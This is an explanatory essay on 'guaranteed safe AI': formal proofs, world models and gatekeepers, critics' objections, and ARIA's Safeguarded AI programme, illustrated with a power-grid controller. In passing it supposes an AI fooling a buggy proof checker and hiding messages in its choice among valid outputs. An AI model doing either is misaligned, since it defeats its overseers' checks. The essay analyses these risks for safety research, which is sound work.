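If a program on a finite machine is safe, a proof of its safety exists, because one could in principle list every state the program can reach and confirm that none is bad. But 300 bits of memory have more possible states than the observable universe has atoms, so a proof can exist that nobody will ever find, and a system without a known proof may still be safe. A proof also needs axioms, and nobody has a complete set for a DNA laboratory. The argument in "Provably Safe Systems: The Only Path to Controllable AGI" shows that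 certainty requires a proof, which is a weaker claim than the one in its title. The abstract is more careful and calls provable safety the only path "which guarantees safe controlled AGI".

Tegmark and Omohundro also write that even the most powerful AGI can't fake safety by proving a false theorem. In practice it could try to fool the proof checker, which is a program and can have bugs, as Lean's kernel did in 2026. They point out that another proof language has a checker of only 300 lines, which leaves far less room for bugs.

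### Specification, world model and verifier

A year later, both men joined a group of 17 that set out a broader framework in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024). The paper splits the problem into three parts. A safety specification states which outcomes are acceptable. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings. A verifier shows that the AI, or each of its outputs, meets the specification according to the world model.

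Suppose an AI balances a national power grid by telling power stations and batteries every five minutes how much to supply. If supply falls short of demand, the generators slow down and the grid's frequency drops below its normal 50 cycles per second (hertz). If the frequency drops too far, equipment disconnects to avoid damage, and a blackout can spread.

A specification for an AI that controls a power grid might require that the grid's frequency never fall below 49.5 hertz. That would not be enough, because the AI could comply by cutting off a city whenever power ran short. The specification would also need to limit disconnections, and somebody would have to decide whether a hospital or a factory loses power first.

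The world model has to say what can go wrong and how the grid will respond. When a power station fails, the remaining generators make up the shortage for a few seconds from the energy of their own spinning. Meanwhile the frequency falls at a rate of about

50 × P / (2 × E) hertz per second

where P is the lost power in gigawatts and E is the energy stored in the spinning generators, in gigawatt-seconds. Suppose the model assumes that the grid never loses more than 1 gigawatt at once, that E is at least 150, and that batteries replace the lost power within 2.5 seconds. The frequency then falls by 0.17 hertz per second and stops at 49.58.

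The verifier needs only this arithmetic to check one failure, but to check the whole grid it has to cover every combination of weather, demand and breakdowns that the model allows. The result is the usual conditional guarantee that the frequency stays above 49.5 Hz if the model is right.

On a sunny Sunday, solar panels, which have no spinning parts, might replace many of the gas-fired stations and reduce E to 100. The same breakdown would then make the frequency fall by 0.25 hertz per second, to about 49.4 hertz before the batteries took over. The proof would still be valid, but only for a model that no longer described the grid.

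### Where "guaranteed" fits

Dalrymple and colleagues do not insist on a full proof. They rank the possible forms of each part on a scale, and the range is wide:

| Part | Weak forms | Middle of the scale | Strong forms |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model (levels 0–5) | None, or a trained simulator that nobody can inspect | Machine-learned models of cause and effect, tested against scientists' models | Models that experts have fully audited, or that someone has proved consistent with physics |
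| Specification (0–7) | Human judges, or rules in plain English that an AI interprets | Formal rules in which neural networks decide what some terms mean | Comprehensive formal rules written by hand; at the very top, everything people want in every context |
| Verifier (0–10) | Ad hoc tests | Automated attacks, or searches that would cover every input if they ran forever | A proved limit on the probability of failure |

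"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" states that strong guarantees need one of the top three levels of verifier. At level 9, for example, the verifier might prove that, according to the model, an electrical grid's frequency has at most a one-in-a-million chance of leaving its permitted range in a particular week. "Guaranteed" is the right word for this result because the verifier has proved the limit.

The formal definition of guaranteed safe AI also allows an "asymptotic guarantee" or "other comparable assurance". An asymptotic method keeps searching for failures, and its estimate of the risk would approach the true value if it could run forever. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, by Nora Ammann, who co-wrote the original paper, explains that nobody can fully trust the estimate at a given moment, because the search may have missed a whole class of failures. If a power grid operator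 stops the search on Friday, calling the grid "guaranteed safe" would overstate the result, because the theorem is about what the search would eventually find.

Dalrymple and colleagues rate the world model, the specification and the verifier on separate scales. A level 9 verifier could therefore work with a machine-learned world model and a specification that uses a neural network to decide what counts as harm. The proof might then show only that the network would not report any harm, and attackers can often fool neural networks with small changes to their inputs. Dalrymple and colleagues disclose all this, and their definition says that the guarantee holds with respect to the world model. Most people will hear only the name "guaranteed safe AI", which omits that condition.

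### Can anyone model the world well enough?

The two best-known critics are Andrew Dickson, who wrote *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), and Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a popular software-testing tool and gave a talk called *Formal Verification is Overrated*. Hatfield-Dodds likes formal verification but thinks the promises in many papers are excessive.

The first objection is that even a small language model is far too large to verify. Omohundro has largely conceded this for transformers, and proposes leaving the network unverified and putting a "gatekeeper" between it and the world. The AI must supply a proof with each proposed action, and the gatekeeper blocks any action whose proof fails. On the power grid, for example, the AI could plan the next five minutes by any method, and the gatekeeper would check only the plan. This avoids the size limits of neural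 network verifiers, but the gatekeeper still needs a world model.

Hatfield-Dodds says of the framework that "you haven't actually solved the problem, you've just moved it around a bit", because someone must still show that the world model matches the world. He would rather people spent the time studying specific threats directly. Dickson makes a similar point with the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Its engineers used formal methods to rule out certain faults in the onboard software but proved nothing about the landing itself. Dickson cites an analysis in which software accounts for only about a fifth of the risk in Mars missions.

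Ammann replies that a model can be vague and still be true, which she calls a sound overapproximation. If the grid's engineers can be sure that the stored energy never falls below 100 gigawatt-seconds, they can prove that the frequency limit holds for every value above that, without knowing the exact value. This would make the grid more expensive, since the batteries would have to respond within 2 seconds instead of 2.5. The engineers also have to be right about the 100 gigawatt-second minimum and right that lightning won't knock out two large power stations at once.

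Dalrymple and colleagues argue that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and that in a world model they are at least written down. This is an advantage because regulators can question written assumptions. But a test on a real power grid doesn't need a model of how the grid responds, because testers can observe the response directly. However, such a test reveals little about situations nobody tried.

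They also argue that an AI able to carry out complicated plans against humanity would need an accurate model of the world, so such models must be possible. This is less convincing, because an attacker needs to predict only the events that matter for one plan, whereas a safety proof has to cover everything the AI might do.

Ammann says the approach suits fields with solid science and little chaos, and she names power grids and supply chains as good candidates. She doesn't consider it promising for chatbots, because natural language is too open-ended. She also limits it to AI that isn't capable enough to discover and exploit new physical principles, whereas Tegmark and Omohundro had claimed that proof would work "no matter how superintelligent an AI is".

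### What counts as harm

Much of the argument about specifications concerns DNA. Tegmark and Omohundro wrote that AI should not produce biological designs "unless they were provably safe for humans". Hatfield-Dodds said proving this would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Dickson thought it would require simulating a human body for years, and noted that a leading project in 2022 had simulated a single minimal cell for 20 minutes. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, most of them far more complex than that one.

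Omohundro replied that he and Tegmark had never meant to judge DNA automatically. A biosafety board would list the permitted sequences, and the proof would show only that the machine can't make anything else. Engineers could plausibly prove that, but it is a much narrower claim than "this design is safe for humans", which the board would have to judge.

Dickson was answering a proposal by Dalrymple and colleagues for an AI that verifies whether a sequence's "risk of harmful applications" stays below a limit. Some defenders accused Dickson of attacking a claim nobody had made, citing the same paper's narrower proposal for machines that provably can't make certain pathogens.

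As a middle course, Ammann suggests checking whether any of a virus's proteins could help it get into a human cell. If none could, the virus can't infect people. The check would wrongly reject some useful gene therapies, but that is acceptable in a cautious test. It also covers only one kind of harm, so a virus that destroyed wheat crops would pass.

A general definition of harm is harder to write. *Safeguarded AI*, Dalrymple's (2024) plan for a British research programme, gives an example in mathematical notation. It requires a less than 1 in 10,000 chance that the AI harms someone who would have been unharmed if it had done nothing. An AI that never does anything passes this test. An AI that fails to prevent an avoidable blackout also passes, because the blackout would have harmed people even if the AI had done nothing. The plan also calls for a separate specification of task success, which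 would have to rule out these cases.

Another critic raised a problem that exists even in pure software. A program might send a series of ordinary requests that triggers an unknown bug in an old database on the internet. To rule this out, the specification would have to describe every system the program could reach. Omohundro answered similar doubts by saying he was focused on securing infrastructure against attacks by AI. That goal is easier to specify, but achieving it wouldn't show that the AI itself is safe.

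A capable AI could also exploit a specification that allows more than one answer. If thousands of schedules would keep the grid stable, the AI could send a hidden message through its choice among them. Ammann proposes requiring a second proof that the chosen answer is the only one that meets the specification. The AI could then only give that answer or refuse, which conveys at most one bit of information. For the grid, the specification would have to single out one schedule, such as the cheapest, with a rule for breaking ties.

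Young argues in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety* that the limits on specifying correct behaviour are fundamental, not just practical. Part of the argument is that even simple forms of checking a system's own meaning are NP-complete. But exact verification of neural networks is also NP-complete, and verifiers still solve many instances.

### After the system is switched on

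A proof about the grid can be right on Monday and out of date by Friday. Dalrymple and colleagues give a formula for this in a footnote. If the world model has at most a probability q of being wrong at each step, a plan with a valid proof stays safe for n steps with a probability of at least

(1 − q)ⁿ

The grid AI makes 288 decisions a day. If q is 1 in 10,000, the lower limit is 97% for a day but only 42% for 30 days. If q is one in a million, the limit is 90% for a year. The proof doesn't provide q, so engineers have to estimate it from experience.

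Dickson expects that guarantees about the physical world will hold, at best, for rough approximations and short periods. Ammann thinks short periods can be enough. In one design she describes, a clever controller runs the system while a simple, cautious one stands by. The verifier only has to prove that the cautious controller could still return the system to safety after the next step or two, not that the clever controller is always safe. If it can't prove that, the cautious controller takes over.

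This makes the proof much easier, but both controllers depend on the same world model. If stored energy is lower than the model predicts, the cautious controller may also act too late. Proving each day's plan separately doesn't improve the chance of staying safe all year unless the operators correct the model during the year.

Dalrymple and colleagues want a monitor to catch a failing model by comparing the model's predictions with what actually happens. If the two disagree, a backup system takes over. On a power grid, a monitor that measured stored energy all day could raise the alarm hours before a breakdown, while one that watched only the frequency would give about two seconds' warning.

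Dickson also asks how anyone can know that the machine in front of them is the one the proof describes. A factory defect or a hidden back door would make the proof irrelevant. Ammann's answer is to combine cryptographic signatures, which tie a proof to a particular system, with tamper-resistant hardware. By 2026 she was listing the problem among the programme's open challenges.

### Whether the past is a guide

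Dickson's most general argument is that if proofs about physical outcomes were practical, people would already be using them, because they would have been valuable long before anyone worried about AI. He finds no engineered system with such a guarantee. The proof behind Mobileye's driving rules covers a model of traffic, and the proofs for the verified helicopter in DARPA's tests cover its software, so neither guarantees a physical outcome.

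Both sides cite bridges. Dalrymple and colleagues report that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within ten years, and that better theory later cut the failure rate to less than 0.4% per decade. Dickson points out that structural engineers still produce estimates, not guarantees. This history supports using mathematics in safety engineering, but it also suggests that society can accept good estimates.

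Omohundro accepts that the lack of precedents is some evidence of difficulty. He thinks it matters less now, because AI is rapidly getting better at mathematics and because attackers will have AI too. In his post, Dickson had already agreed that AI would help with proofs. He objected that the greatest difficulties come before the proofs, in modelling and specification, and that an AI able to solve those might arrive too late. Tegmark and Omohundro acknowledge a related risk that an AI able to turn everything it knows into verifiable code may already have to be an AGI.

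### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

In 2024 Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a government-funded research body, committed £59 million to a programme based on the idea, led by David Dalrymple. His thesis for the programme had the subtitle "constructing guaranteed safety", though an accessible copy of the same version says "constructing safety by design". Advanced AI would help experts write world models and specifications, train controllers that a computer could verify, and search for the proofs. ARIA hoped to show by the end of the programme that this worked in at least one field, such as balancing a power grid.

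Dalrymple's larger political aim was to create a worldwide scientific consensus that people should use frontier AI only inside systems with quantitative guarantees. In his simplified model of the AI race, competitors could agree to this limit if the work took less than 15 years and produced more than 5% of the value of unrestricted AI.

The thesis also acknowledged some gaps. The trained controller would first have to be shown to work, "albeit in simulation". A tool to ensure that a deployed network computes exactly what the verifier checked was only a "stretch goal", although rounding errors at that step can break a proof.

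Public descriptions were simpler. ARIA promised the kind of guarantees "we have come to expect for nuclear power and passenger aviation", industries that also depend heavily on testing, backup systems and estimated failure rates. ARIA's *Developing a 'Safeguarded AI' programme with guaranteed safety standards* (2024) described the gatekeeper as "acting as a safety guarantee" for an AI system. The Next Web's *'British DARPA' to build AI gatekeepers for 'quantitative safety guarantees'* (2024) described "a probabilistic guarantee that no harm will result". That phrase is too strong, because a probabilistic guarantee limits the chance of harm but does not rule it out.

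The programme changed direction in November 2025. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that general-purpose AI had improved faster than he expected, and that he now thought ordinary frontier models would soon have most of the abilities the project needed. ARIA therefore stopped selecting a team to develop specialised AI, shortly before applications closed. Dalrymple's new candidate for a first demonstration was a formally verified firewall.

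Ammann later took over as director and set out a new plan in May 2026. Ammann, in *Safeguarded AI*, reports that ARIA moved the £18 million meant for machine learning into tools for modelling and proof. She also writes that timely international consensus on gatekeepers "has become less likely". The programme now aims to make society more resilient and will start with cybersecurity. The two plans describe their goals quite differently:

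| | Dalrymple, 2024 | Ammann, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What the guarantee covers | An AI agent's effects on the world | Code, models and control systems that AI produces |
| What success would bring | "a viable and scalable path to safe transformative AI" | "societal resilience takes a step-change forward" |
| How it would spread | Global agreement to deploy frontier AI only with guarantees | Free tools that other people can build on |
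| First demonstration | A physical system, such as a power grid | Cybersecurity |

Proposals still use the word "guarantee", but they now apply it mainly to things that AI makes. Such guarantees are easier to achieve, but they do less to address the fear of losing control of AI, because a dangerous AI could still write a perfectly verified firewall.

ARIA also cancelled its planned second call for projects on physical systems, though the first-phase projects continue and grid balancing remains on its list of possible uses. The programme's current web page, *Safeguarded AI*, says that events had falsified the hypothesis that "high-risk dual-use AI might not be made openly available". A gatekeeper does little good if people can download an equally capable AI that doesn't have one. The change in plans is therefore little evidence about whether a gatekeeper would work on a power grid, because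 ARIA dropped the second phase before anyone could find out.

ARIA's call for cybersecurity projects, *Safeguarded AI* (2026), claims that if engineers can specify a system's possible behaviours and prove that the code stays within them, "there is nothing left for the attacker to find". A footnote excludes phishing, bad configuration, tampering with suppliers and physical attacks, and the call estimates that the attacks it does cover account for only 30–40% of the cost of cybercrime. It also warns that the specification may be incomplete and that assumptions may fail in use. ARIA therefore sought a team of hackers to attack every verified system at the end of each eight-week cycle.

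ARIA has since given £22 million to eight projects, including work on containing AI agents and on code used in millions of Android devices. *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*, an essay from ARIA, leaves open whether AI-written proofs are ready for critical software in industry.

### What cheap proofs change

Tegmark and Omohundro divided the work into four steps: find a method, specify what the code must do, write the code, and prove that it meets the specification. In 2023 they thought the last two were the hard ones. The developers of seL4 had needed about 27 person-years to verify 9,300 lines of code, or roughly 340 lines per person per year.

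Writing code and proving that it meets its specification have since become much easier. In a 2025 test with 12,504 specifications, AI models wrote code and a valid proof for 82% of the tasks in one programming language, 44% in another and 27% in Lean. In a later *Provably Safe AI* talk, Tegmark reported that success at the easier task of verifying existing code had risen from 68% to 96% in a year. By April 2026, AI agents had written and verified lean-zip. AI has also proved theorems that mathematicians had tried to prove for decades, and computers have checked some of those proofs line by line.

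This progress doesn't resolve most of Dickson's doubts about physical models, because they don't depend on how hard proofs are to find. It does weaken the argument that verification is too slow and expensive for ordinary software. Hatfield-Dodds's complaint that verified software can't compete with machine learning is also less persuasive now, at least for tasks that programmers can specify.

The second step hasn't clearly become easier. In Tegmark's talk, a human still writes the specification. AI can suggest rules and look for cases they miss, as Ammann hoped, but AI reviewers overlooked wrong statements in the project to formalise statistical learning theory. Ammann now argues that as proofs multiply, trust "concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions", which people will have to check carefully.

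A further problem with world models is that checking them takes observations as well as reasoning. Suppose the grid's engineers wanted to show, from records alone, that their model is wrong in at most one five-minute step in a million. To be 95% confident, they would need about three million steps without an error, which is more than 28 years of data, and AI couldn't speed up the collection. Testing parts of the model separately would take less time, but the engineers would have to assume that the parts behave the same way together.

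Proofs that take less work could still prevent many of the failures in privacy and verification software. If developers had to prove that their code matched the privacy theorem, the proof would have failed on the wrong variable in SmartNoise and the missing logarithms in other tools. A machine-checked calculation would have rejected OhmConnect's epsilon. The Census Bureau could have had a complete proof for its system before using it. Neural network verifiers could prove results for the rounded arithmetic that a particular chip performs, and a separate checker could check each result. Proofs could also cover the unverified code around a verified program, where testers found most of the bugs.

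Some failures would become visible sooner but would not be resolved. A proof that required Poisson sampling would fail for a program that shuffles its data, and the developers would still have to choose between changing the program and publishing a larger epsilon.

Proofs would not prevent other failures. A proof could not make up for a car's sensors failing to detect ice on the road, or supply the rule about part-time staff that was missing from the parental leave policy Amazon's tool checked. Apple could also have verified all its code without disclosing epsilon, the privacy loss parameter.

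Faster proofs may make the label "formally verified" less informative. When a proof took years, people mostly attempted to prove properties that mattered. An AI can now prove hundreds of easy properties in an afternoon, and a vendor could truthfully apply the label to the result. Buyers would need to read the specification to learn whether any of those properties protects them.
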